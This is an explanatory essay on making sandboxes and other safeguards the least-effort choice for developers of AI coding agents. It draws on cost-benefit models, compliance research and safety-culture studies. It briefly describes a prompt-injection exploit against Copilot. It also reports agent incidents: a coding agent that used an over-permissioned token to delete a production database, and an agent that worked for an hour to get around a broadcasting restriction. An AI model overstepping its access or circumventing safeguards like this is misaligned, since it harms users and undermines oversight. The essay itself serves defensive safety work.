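# Making the safe path the path of least resistance for AI developers

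## What it means to make safety the easy option

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and use websites. Whoever sets one up must choose how much of the computer it can reach. Full access takes no preparation. The safer choice is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach, but building one can take an afternoon. A developer with other work to do may well grant full access instead. Tools, platforms and laws can all change that choice. If the safer setup also takes the least effort, safety depends less on enforcement.

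In *Secure & Dangerous Claude Code + VS Code setup*, Warski (2026) describes trying to let the coding agent Claude Code work through programming tasks alone, without leaking a private login key or reading files outside the project. Building a container for it took "a couple of hours", perhaps half of them wasted on bad advice from an AI. The finished container still left the network open, so the agent could have sent the whole codebase anywhere. Warski put off fixing this until a second version.

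*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares published accounts from several experienced programmers, who differ on how much access to give an agent. Simon Willison holds that running coding agents in a sandbox is the only credible solution, while Peter Steinberger gives a coding agent the whole projects folder and describes another assistant with access to everything on all of Steinberger's computers. But in the talk *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison also reports "enormous value" from agents with as few restrictions as possible, along with deep concern about the risks.

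### Agents, developers and safeguards

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's model, which only produces text, can take actions. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured request to use one. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes the next request. This loop can run hundreds of times in a session, and on a personal machine it normally runs with all the privileges of the person who started it.

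Definitions of "agent" differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a system only if it can work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal over several steps, change its environment through tools and handle loosely worded instructions. The ability to change its environment matters most for safety, because an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only once somebody acts on it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 involving a coding agent at PocketOS. The agent hit a credential mismatch while working in a test environment, found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data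 from its own copies.

"Developer" covers anyone who trains a model, builds an agent or a framework for agents, or sets up an agent for use. These are often different people. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* mentions that Trellix, a cybersecurity firm, and Block, a financial services company, have built agents on Anthropic's models. A programmer who installs Claude Code on a laptop is also a developer, but has much less time and expertise to devote to safety than the company that trained the model.

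A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm from an AI system. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safeguards available for AI agents. Filters can screen what the model reads and the actions it requests, monitors can watch the agent at work, and a person can approve its actions. Access controls limit the accounts and keys an agent can use. The builder can also separate the parts of the system that handle untrusted text from those that hold privileges, or train the model to resist misleading input.

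Much of this work responds to prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page, file or tool result makes an agent follow someone else's instructions. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on the malicious content. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) classifies the case as a demonstrated exploit because nobody documented harm to a customer.

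A sandbox helps against both attacks and honest mistakes because it restricts what a command can access, whatever the reason for the command. It protects only what is outside the sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox works only if all the relevant effects pass through it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that an agent with network access can still leak anything it can read, and that an agent with a writable project folder can still damage the project.

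Friction is the time, effort and interruption that a safeguard imposes on the person who uses it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists slower performance and the work of writing policies and instrumenting the system. Sandboxes add more irritating friction. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then offers to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people turn the sandbox off. Restrictions may also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, though this effect seems to vary. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under progressively tighter security policies and found that the tighter policies did not degrade performance uniformly.

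### The cost inequality

A simple model puts these considerations on one scale. A developer who weighs costs takes the safe option when

*c* < *pL* + *b*

Here *c* combines the extra time, extra money and lost capability that come with choosing the safe option over the unsafe one. The chance that skipping the safeguard leads to a loss is *p*, and *L* is the part of that loss that the developer bears. The term *b* covers any other benefit of being safe, such as a customer's trust or a lower insurance premium.

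This inequality closely resembles a legal test for negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of injury, and *L* is the size of the injury. Feldman and Kim (2002) note that the law and economics literature treats the opinion as the first use of cost-benefit analysis to decide negligence. Hand's test sets a standard for what a defendant ought to have done, while the developer's inequality predicts what a calculating person will do.

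Precautions rarely remove all the danger, so *p* should be the difference between the risk without the precaution and the risk with it, which is how Weil reads the probability in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. If an unprotected agent has a 0.7% chance of causing a given loss and a sandboxed one has a 0.2% chance, then *p* is 0.5%. Feldman and Frost's *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* instead treats precaution as a yes-or-no choice that brings the probability of an accident to zero.

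Suppose that setting up a sandbox takes an afternoon of the developer's time, worth $200, that *p* is 0.5%, and that *L*, the loss the developer would bear, is $20,000. Then *pL* is $100, which is less than the sandbox costs. If the sandbox has no other benefit, the developer skips it, and on these figures is right to do so. Any one of three remedies would reverse the decision.

| Situation | *c* | *pL* + *b* | Decision |
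|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 | $100 | Skip the sandbox |
| A better tool cuts *c* to $50 | $50 | $100 | Use it |
| Inspection raises *p* to 1.5% | $200 | $300 | Use it |
| A reward adds *b* = $150 | $200 | $250 | Use it |

In the inspection row, the chance of a loss rises because developers who are caught pay a penalty, even though their agents are no more dangerous. If inspectors catch one unprotected developer in a hundred and the penalty is the same $20,000, the chance of losing that sum rises by one percentage point.

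All three remedies depend on the developer's beliefs. Suppose an optimistic developer puts the accident risk at 0.1%. Then *pL* is only $20, too little to justify even the $50 tool, and the $150 reward brings the total to $170, still short of $200. Inspection still works, at $220 against $200, provided that the developer believes the threat of inspection. If the sandbox costs nothing, the optimist uses it too, because any positive risk is enough. If *c* is negative, even someone who sees no risk at all has a reason to use it. The safe path can therefore be the easiest one when *c* is zero or less, because nobody then needs to estimate *p* or *L*.

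Some sandboxes now come close to making safety the easy option. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, estimates that its beginner's guide takes 15 minutes. One command starts Claude Code inside a small virtual machine. The agent can access only the project folder, connects to the network through a proxy and never holds the real access key. After the first run, sandboxes start in seconds. At $50 an hour, 15 minutes of setup costs $12.50, compared with $200 for a four-hour afternoon, though a project that needs unusual files or sites will take longer.

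The same sandbox can also save effort. Claude Code normally shows permission prompts so that a person can approve an action before it runs. Inside Docker's sandbox it runs without them, and a University of Cambridge guide describes the same routine. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's built-in sandbox to people who want fewer prompts in everyday work. For someone who has been answering prompts all day, *c* may well be negative. Someone who has already turned the prompts off on an unprotected machine saves no effort and still has to spend time on setup. Easy versions can also protect less. The built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code's file tools still run directly on the host machine.

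### Putting numbers on real agents

Reports of individual losses give some idea of *L*. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset and discovered a $2,400 bill six months later for an environment that should have cost about $30. On the public issue tracker for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, one user, lasertiger, put the cost of a botched server reboot at more than $10,000. Not all losses are financial. Among the file-related cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, 40% of those with known recoverability were unrecoverable. The $20,000 in the example is therefore on the high side for a single developer, but probably low for a company that permanently loses its production database.

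Nobody has a good figure for *p*. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures in public issue reports and rated 326 of them high or critical. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, and *The Agent Incident Registry* holds 487 records. All three count failures that somebody chose to disclose but not the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so none gives a probability. People who report a failure are also likely to have suffered a bad one, which makes failures look more severe than they typically are.

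A developer who tried this calculation would therefore be guessing at its most important term, and people often don't calculate this way anyway. Habit, fatigue and the example of colleagues also affect compliance. Zhong and colleagues found that some users turned off all approval because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. The inequality is still useful for predicting the direction of change. A less burdensome safeguard or a larger personal loss should make the safe choice more common, even among people who never do the calculation.

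### When other people bear the harm

The developer counts only *L*, but the total harm, *H*, may be far larger. The two are nearly the same when an agent wipes its developer's own laptop, but not when it leaks customers' data. Kim and colleagues cite incidents in which flaws in agents exposed users' chat histories and personal information, and most of that harm falls on the users.

In the example of the $200 sandbox, suppose that a leak does $200,000 of harm in total, of which the developer bears $20,000. The developer still compares $200 with its own expected loss of $100 and skips the sandbox. But the expected harm to everyone, *pH*, is $1,000, so the sandbox is worth buying. The same is true of any safeguard that costs between $100 and $1,000. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* recounts an example from the car industry, in which Ford argued in the 1970s that it had not been negligent in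 leaving out an $11-per-car feature meant to prevent deadly explosions in its Pinto.

Liability law narrows the gap by making the party that caused the harm pay for it. Harvard's *Legal Theory* contrasts the two main rules. Under negligence, defendants pay for the harm their unreasonable conduct causes, while under strict liability they pay for all the harm they cause. In the example, either rule should work if victims can trace the leak and courts measure the risk correctly. Skipping the sandbox is negligent because $200 is less than $1,000.

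Negligence and strict liability give different results when a safeguard costs more than the harm it would prevent. If the sandbox cost $1,500, a court applying Hand's formula would excuse the developer for not using it, and each agent would leave outsiders with $1,000 of expected harm and no compensation. Weil argues that negligence therefore encourages too much of a risky activity, even when courts apply it perfectly, and gives people too little reason to choose a less dangerous version. Applied to agents, the argument implies that a developer could run a thousand of them, or give each one broader access than its task requires, without paying for all the expected harm, whereas under strict liability it would be liable for the harm any of them caused.

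Weil recommends strict liability for only some harms, because victims can take precautions too, and full compensation weakens their reason to do so. Weil would keep negligence for harm between parties to a voluntary transaction. When a third party is harmed and neither side was careless, Weil would divide the loss according to how far each side's conduct caused it. A business that buys an agent can ask about its sandbox and negotiate the price. Customers whose records are in that business's database usually cannot, so the case for moving the loss onto developers is strongest when those customers are harmed.

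### What tools, platforms and laws can each change

Toolmakers mainly lower *c*. They can make a sandbox start with one command, or stop it from breaking ordinary builds. They can also reduce the loss, *L*, with backups and undo functions. In the three database deletions that Kaya and colleagues describe, instructions to the agent failed to prevent the damage, and a layer the agent could not reach saved the data. After the PocketOS deletion, the hosting provider changed its interface to delay deletions. In the inequality, a smaller *L* also weakens the developer's reason to add a sandbox, but a developer who skips one then has less to lose.

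Platforms control the starting point, and because *c* measures the difference between the two routes, they can lower it by making the dangerous route slower or the safe route quicker. WordPress' *Defensive Data Design* (2026) proposes doing both when agents edit websites, so that moving something to the trash or proposing a draft is easy, while deleting or publishing is very hard. An employer can go further and remove the choice. Anthropic lets organisations impose the built-in sandbox through centrally managed settings, but a team's shared standard container remains a convention unless the organisation also controls what its staff can install.

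Laws mostly change the other side of the inequality. Liability raises *L* towards *H*. Inspection raises *p*, and inspectors usually start with advice and hold severe penalties in reserve. A safe harbour, a legal rule that protects those who follow a stated practice from some liability or penalty, adds to *b*. A duty to disclose can also add to *b*, because customers can reward only the safety they can see. At present they can see little. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

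## Why developers leave safeguards out

A developer who skips a sandbox may have decided that using it was more trouble than it was worth. The same developer may also be tired of other security chores, follow what colleagues do, or resent a rule nobody explained. Researchers have several explanations for why people follow safety rules, most of them based on studies of office workers, taxpayers and regulated businesses. These explanations differ on how much behavior will change when a safeguard becomes easier to use.

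### A limited budget of effort

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the personal burdens and benefits of complying, and what they thought it did for the company. The researchers concluded that people have a limited amount of effort to give to security, which they called the compliance budget, and that people comply less once they reach that limit. They advise managers to treat this budget like a financial one and use it where compliance matters most.

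Sasse adds in *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden an observer would measure, and that it builds up across tasks. In one example, people spent 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Some employees found ways around such demands, including gadgets that jiggled the mouse so the screen never locked.

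Seventeen interviews can suggest that a limit exists, but they can't establish how large it is or how much it varies. A larger set of interviews also suggests a limit. *Comply or die is dead* analyses the reasons 126 employees gave for not complying and identifies a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

On this account, an easier safeguard uses up less of the effort developers will give to security, so more people should adopt it and have some effort left for other precautions. But the limit applies to all their security work combined. If a developer will tolerate 15 minutes of security work a day and the employer's rules already demand 40, cutting the time spent on the sandbox from ten minutes to two still leaves 32. The developer will drop something, and it could be the sandbox. Developers are also slow to notice when a safeguard gets easier. Someone who struggled with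 a sandbox last year will probably expect the same trouble from its replacement.

### When ignoring advice is reasonable

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that users are often right to ignore security advice. Following the advice takes everybody daily effort but benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours, the average user loses six minutes a year. Any advice that takes more than about one second a day therefore wastes more time than the attack does.

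Herley applies the same arithmetic to phishing, in which fake websites trick people into giving away their passwords. The standard advice was to read web addresses carefully. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, which at ten hours per victim is an average loss of 2.22 minutes per user. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times what it would save even if it stopped every attack. Herley put annual phishing losses in the United States at $60 million, or 33 cents for each adult online. With losses this small and banks generally refunding customers, *L* in the cost inequality was close to zero.

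Herley argues for better advice. He wants experts to measure actual harm, drop outdated instructions and rank the rest, so that people know which few matter.

Safeguards for AI agents may be more worth the effort than following phishing advice was, because a single loss can be large and the developer often bears part of it. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of costing its developer $10,000, the expected loss is $100, or two hours of work at $50 an hour. A safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worth up to 30 seconds of each working day. A 15-minute sandbox setup fits easily within that limit, but a long stream of permission prompts exceeds it, which helps explain approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them. The 1% is a guess, and a more optimistic developer would allow much less time.

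Herley's account, like the cost inequality, predicts that users will adopt an easier safeguard once its benefit to them outweighs the burden of using it, whatever they think of the rule.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested whether people behave this way when real money is at stake. They recruited 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account that paid up to $5. They told each participant the exact chance (1%, 20% or 50%) that a program would "hack" and empty the account. Participants could turn on two-factor authentication, which required a code from their phone at each login and cut the risk by 50% or 90%.

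Slightly more than half of the participants made the choice that was best for them. In the medium-risk groups, the share was 58% in the first round and 69% in the second. Knowing how long the extra login step took affected their decisions, and the stated risk had a smaller effect. Their earlier choices were the best predictor, accounting for about 35% of the variation. New developers may therefore be more likely to adopt an easier sandbox than developers who are used to working without one. Developers, unlike the participants, don't know their exact odds, so their ordinary decisions about agents are probably less well calculated.

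### Duty and other people

Businesses often comply with environmental rules more than the expected fines would justify. In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Winter and May (2001) studied why Danish farmers comply. They distinguished calculated motives (costs and penalties), social motives (such as wanting the approval of others) and normative motives (such as a sense of duty). Normative and social motives were as influential as calculated ones, and awareness of the rules also played a critical role.

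The balance of motives for compliance varies by industry. May (2004), in *Compliance Motivations*, studied why homebuilders follow building codes and stressed good intentions and a sense of obligation. But Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009), in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, studied the environmental performance of trucking companies and found that social norms and pressures were not enough there. A freelance programmer running an agent at home may be more like the trucking companies, because few outsiders can see how the agent is set up.

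For *Symmetric and asymmetric motivations for compliance and violation*, Yan, van der Heijden and van Rooij studied how motives combine by interviewing 101 vegetable farmers in the Chinese province of Hunan about two pesticide rules. The rule on which pesticides they could use was broken by 13% of farmers, by their own admission, and the rule on how long to wait between spraying and harvesting by 59%. Farmers tended to comply when they saw the law as a moral authority, believed that others complied and expected compliance to bring them more gains than losses. Those with the opposite views and expectations tended to break the rules. Fear of punishment did not follow this pattern, and its absence did not simply have the opposite effect of its presence.

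If several motives work together, making a safeguard easier to use changes only some of them. It reduces the effort that developers weigh against the benefits, and it helps people who want to comply but lack the skill. Yan and colleagues recall an older typology that calls firms "organisationally incompetent" if they are willing to obey but do not know the law or lack the internal controls. A small company with no security staff fits this description, and a sandbox that starts with one command should help it a great deal. The sandbox does not help a developer who has never heard of it, though it may have an indirect social effect, because each new user makes sandboxing look more normal to colleagues.

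### Fairness and attitudes to authority

Psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) drew on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom were interviewed again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate reported obeying everyday laws more often, and the perceived risk of punishment explained less of the difference in obedience. Their views of legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair. They cared about being heard and treated with respect, even when the decision went against them.

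Tyler's finding implies that making a rule easy to follow will do little if people consider it unfair. A developer may accept a slow sandbox from a manager who explained the reasons for it and listened to complaints, but look for a way around a fast one if the company imposes it without explanation and refuses every request for an exception. Fixing a sandbox's worst annoyances could still help by showing that the people who set the rule take complaints seriously.

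Valerie Braithwaite's *Resistant and dismissive defiance towards tax authorities* describes five "motivational postures" that people take towards a tax authority. Committed people believe in the system, while those who capitulate go along with it because it has power over them. Resisters think the authority treats people badly and say so. The disengaged have stopped caring what it wants, and game players look for ways to follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

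*Taxation Threat, Motivational Postures, and Responsive Regulation* (2007) compares 3,253 randomly chosen Australian taxpayers with 2,292 who were in conflict with the tax office. Three ways of coping shaped people's postures toward the tax office in both groups: thinking morally, feeling oppressed and taking control. All three were stronger among those in conflict, which suggests that people who fight a regulator are often thinking about right and wrong. The article recommends that tax officials reduce taxpayers' sense of oppression and strengthen their moral thinking.

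Based on these postures, an easier sandbox should affect some developers more than others. A committed developer would have used one anyway and now saves time. One who has capitulated uses whatever the employer installs. A resister may want a say in the design. A disengaged developer will probably never read the announcement, so the sandbox needs to be on already. A game player might satisfy the policy by running the agent in the sandbox, but give the sandbox access to the whole disk, which leaves the files on it unprotected.

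### Where the predictions conflict

The disagreement is clearest when a company changes only ease or only fairness. Suppose one company replaces a troublesome sandbox with a quick one and makes it compulsory without explanation. Herley would expect most people to use it. Tyler would expect some resentment, and Braithwaite's resisters and game players would look for loopholes. A second company keeps the troublesome sandbox but consults its developers and explains the risk. Tyler would expect compliance to improve, but Herley would expect no improvement unless the explanation changed the developers' estimate of the danger.

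The compliance budget is a third explanation. Both results depend on what else the company asks of its staff, so a safeguard that passes Herley's test by itself can still fail if it comes after a dozen others.

The evidence cannot settle whether effort or a sense of duty and fairness has more influence on developers' use of safeguards for agents. Studies that emphasize effort mostly concern small, repeated security chores, while those that emphasize duty and fairness mostly concern laws with a visible moral purpose, such as limits on pollution. Sandboxing an agent feels like a chore, but when the agent handles customers' data, it also protects people who have no say in whether the sandbox is used. Effort is probably the better guide to what developers do day to day, but fairness should matter more once an employer or a government makes the safeguard compulsory.

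### Whether convenience weakens commitment

If safety becomes effortless or profitable, people may stop seeing it as a duty and then refuse safeguards that take effort or lose money. Economists call this crowding out. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents had apparently come to see lateness as a service they could buy. Similarly, Winter and May's Danish study found that coercion by inspectors could backfire.

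Rewards do not always have this effect. *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013) reviewed field studies and found that offering donors rewards such as gift cards generally increased donations.

Convenience also differs from a fine or a payment because it doesn't put a price on the developer's choice. The day-care fine let parents feel that they had paid for picking up their children late. A sandbox that starts in seconds leaves the developer's existing reasons for using it intact. The evidence on crowding out therefore bears more on penalties, insurance discounts and safe harbours than on better tools. Once a reward ends, developers may have less goodwill than they had before it began.

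Convenience may still make developers less attentive. Those who have never had to think about isolation may not notice when an action falls outside the sandbox, as actions taken with Claude Code's file tools do. Better labelling would help more with this than moral commitment would.

### What people who build agents report

Most of this research concerns employees, taxpayers and regulated firms, who must follow someone else's rules and often answer to an inspector. A developer setting up an agent may have no such rules or inspector, and usually has the skill to remove whatever gets in the way. Two interview studies from 2026 deal with agent builders directly.

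For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering. The interviews took place between February and May 2026 and lasted 60 to 75 minutes each. Ten interviewees worked on general-purpose coding agents, eight on agents for particular jobs such as handling outages, and two on supporting infrastructure. The researchers then put their findings to a wider group in an online survey. They received 89 responses and excluded nine from people who showed too little evidence of having built an agent. Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants, supplied 55 of the remaining 80.

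Some teams held back safeguards because they feared losing performance, even when they recognised the danger. "Everyone knows it is dangerous," one practitioner said, but for efficiency "we run with our eyes closed". The team dealt with problems when they came up. More training about risk would be unlikely to change this, because the team already knew the danger. The remark fits Herley's account fairly well, except that some of the harm may fall on people outside the team. The behaviour also has a social side, since "everyone" was doing the same.

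Lyu and colleagues describe two incidents in which safeguards failed. In one, an agent in a production system treated a restriction on broadcasting messages as an obstacle to its task and worked for nearly an hour before getting around it. In the other, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which took in more text than they could hold. Their instructions, including the safeguard, dropped out of the text they were working from, and they deleted the user's home directory.

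The proposed remedy is to enforce the most important limits outside the model's instructions. A separate program can intercept risky tool calls. The agent can also run in a sandbox with only the access it needs and ask a person to authorise the riskiest steps. In the survey, 80.8% of respondents rated this approach effective, the third-highest rating among the study's 12 recommended practices, behind turning recurring project knowledge into reusable instructions (83.8%) and having agents ask a human when they lack information (83.5%). The rating measures whether practitioners believe the approach works, not whether they use it, and the interviews suggest that belief and use can differ widely.

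*SafePro* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, also supports the distrust of written instructions. It added explicit safety instructions to the prompts of three models and ran them on 100 tasks. Unsafe behaviour fell by 5–10% but remained common. Making safeguards convenient helps only if they work, and a developer with little effort to spare may well stop at this one because adding a paragraph to a prompt is about the easiest safeguard there is.

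The interviews also include a case that looks much like an exhausted compliance budget. Code review is a safeguard, and coding agents have greatly increased the amount of code to review. One practitioner said that a week's changes used to run to a few hundred lines and now reach 10,000 or 20,000, and that "People have started to give up." Another knew of a "landmine" in AI-generated code but felt unable to stop because of delivery pressure, which can affect a whole organisation as well as one person.

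These are self-reports from a small group. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and all of them build the systems they described, which could make their accounts too favourable. That bias makes their admissions about safety more believable, since they had little to gain from making them. But the study reports only that teams were "sometimes" reluctant, which does not establish how common the problem is.

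Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, asked 35 developers at IBM what stood in the way of reducing their agents' risks. The developers most often mentioned the engineering effort required (22 developers). They also mentioned limited ownership of the risk (15), lost performance (12), competing business priorities (10) and time pressure (9). One developer said of restricting an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Eleven developers gave priority to risks that could bring legal or financial penalties. All 35 worked for one company and had already dealt with agent risks, so the average developer may well do less to reduce them.

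Making a safeguard easy might lead developers to see the danger it addresses as less urgent and give it low priority. When the developers ranked risks by importance, they tended to put a risk lower if its fix looked straightforward and higher if nobody yet understood how to fix it. However, the exercise measured priority rather than use, and a team could reasonably rank a risk low because it expected to deal with it quickly. An easy fix is most likely to be neglected when someone still has to remember to apply it.

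Making safeguards easier to add also does little when another team has to fix the problem. One developer's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw, but the team that owned the tool said fixing it was "not a priority for them". The developer's team could not repair the tool, so they had to look for workarounds.

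## How organisations drift towards risk, and what safety culture changes

A team that sets up an agent safely may not keep it that way. On a busy day somebody skips a check or widens the agent's access to finish a job, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes routine. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk, built a general model of this drift. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that pressure to cut costs had gradually moved the organisations behind disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl towards an accident, and that these disasters were not coincidences of independent errors.

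### Rasmussen's three boundaries

In Rasmussen's model, everyday work moves around within three boundaries. The organisation fails economically if work crosses the first, workers find the workload unacceptable if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third, where someone may lose control of a dangerous process. Written procedures never settle every detail, so people can try small variations, which he likens to the random movement of gas molecules.

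Two pressures give these movements a direction. Managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both pressures move work towards the safety boundary, and an accident may follow if people cross it and cannot get back.

Organisations can drift towards risk without anyone being reckless. Rasmussen traces the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions that different people made at different times. A shipyard had added equipment, trucks carried excess loads, and managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, which changed the docking procedure. Each group was trying to save money in its own area, and none could see how its decisions combined with those of the others.

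Backup safeguards can hide the drift. Suppose an agent attempts 20 dangerous actions a year, and three independent safeguards each let through 10% of them. Only one action in a thousand gets past all three, so the team should expect harm about once in 50 years. If somebody turns one safeguard off, the expected rate rises to once in five years. The team still has about an 82% chance of no harm in the next year, and may well conclude that the safeguard was unnecessary. Turning off a second one leads to about two harmful actions a year. Real safeguards often share weaknesses, so three of them usually protect less than this.

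In this model, ease of use affects safety because friction acts on people every day. The cost inequality describes a single decision to use a sandbox, but developers face that decision repeatedly, including when the sandbox breaks a build or a release is late. Training and warnings encourage them to keep using it, but Rasmussen held that a safety campaign works only while it continuously counters the demands of the work. Making the safeguard easier to use reduces the pressure to take risks in the first place. If working inside the sandbox is quicker than working outside it, people looking for the least effort will stay inside. Managers may still want to give the agent more access so that it can do more.

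Extra protection can also encourage people to take more risk. Rasmussen gives the examples of radar and anti-lock brakes, whose users adapted to them and used up some of the added safety margin. A team with a good sandbox might similarly give its agent riskier jobs. Rasmussen preferred to make the safety boundary visible and let people practise working near it. For an agent, that could mean a clear signal whenever an action is about to take effect outside the sandbox.

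Rasmussen drew this model largely from accident investigations, which limits the evidence for it. Investigators look at organisations that had a disaster and find drift in their past. Other organisations may have drifted just as far without an accident, or noticed the drift and corrected it. The model also gives no way to calculate how fast a team is drifting or how close it is to the boundary.

### How warning signs become normal

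Organisations can drift towards risk even when people work diligently and follow the rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after take-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers looked for the cause each time and fixed it, at one point adding a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Engineers warned about the low temperatures before Challenger's last launch but did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

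Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which people depart from a safety standard, see no harm, and come to treat the departure as normal. The next departure looks small because they compare it with the new normal.

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's account of studying the three most controversial rule violations and finding that all were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". A waiver was a formal procedure at NASA, but the official commission had taken waivers to mean that managers were recklessly ignoring requirements. In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, so damaged O-rings did not stand out as a warning. Foam debris, which led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, did not stand out either.

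Making safety more convenient would not have solved this problem, because NASA's engineers were already working hard and following the procedures. A firm limit, set before anyone had a launch to defend, might have helped more. The same drift could happen in an agent's sandbox that blocks all websites except those on an approved list. If the team properly approves one more site each week, every addition looks reasonable next to the previous week's list, but after a year the sandbox may block very little. Comparing the current list with the original would reveal the change.

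Normalised deviance is easier to recognise after an accident than before one. Most of the shuttle's anomalies did not cause an accident, and if NASA had stopped flying for every one, the shuttle would hardly have flown at all. Vaughan's account explains how people can miss a serious warning, but it is less helpful for picking that warning out from dozens of harmless ones.

### What safety culture means

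Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation treats risk when nobody is checking. The psychologist James Reason thought managers could build one deliberately. *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) argues that adults' values are extremely hard to change, but that it is fairly practical to change what adults do together, and that a safety culture grows out of such practices.

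The most important practice is reporting, because a company without accidents has few other ways to learn how close it has come to one. Staff have to be willing to report their own errors and near misses, which they will not do if they expect punishment. James Reason nevertheless rejects a complete amnesty, because staff would find it unfair to excuse sabotage or recklessness. A just culture protects people who make honest mistakes and makes clear in advance which behaviour will still be punished. The organisation also has to learn from the reports and be willing to make large changes when necessary. Reason adds that it should be flexible, letting the people with the most expertise take over decisions in a fast-moving situation.

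Reason names five conditions that make people report more often and more usefully. Three build trust: protection from discipline, confidentiality, and a separation between the people who collect reports and those who can punish. The other two are quick, useful feedback and an easy way to report. A one-click form for reporting an agent's mistakes would meet only the last condition, and few people would use it if their reports went straight to the manager who decides on promotions.

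British Airways tried to meet these conditions in the 1990s. It promised not to discipline crew members who reported an incident, except in the rare cases where they had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent colleague would have taken. Reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while those in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. This is encouraging, but without a comparison airline nobody can say how much of the fall came from the reporting system.

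Reason also points out that a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident in 1995 varied by a factor of 42 between airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million. Airlines fly similar aircraft and train their crews to similar standards, so Reason attributes most of the difference to safety culture. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, and airlines also differ in money, airports, weather and the quality of their national regulators.

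### Measuring it, and the problem of cause and effect

Researchers usually measure safety culture by surveying employees about safety climate, which is their perception of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. They average the answers for each team or site and compare them with accident records. Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, compared survey answers with each site's records of incidents, such as fires and chemical releases, from the year before the survey and the year after. Employees' ratings of routine housekeeping were related to environmental incidents in both years.

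Accidents may shape safety climate, since climate is correlated with past injuries. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) examined this possibility in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They cite an earlier meta-analysis by Clarke that found a correlation of −0.33 between safety climate and injuries after climate was surveyed, and −0.22 for injuries before, meaning that a better climate went with fewer injuries. Squaring the correlations shows that climate accounted for about 11% of the variation in later injuries and shared about 5% with earlier ones.

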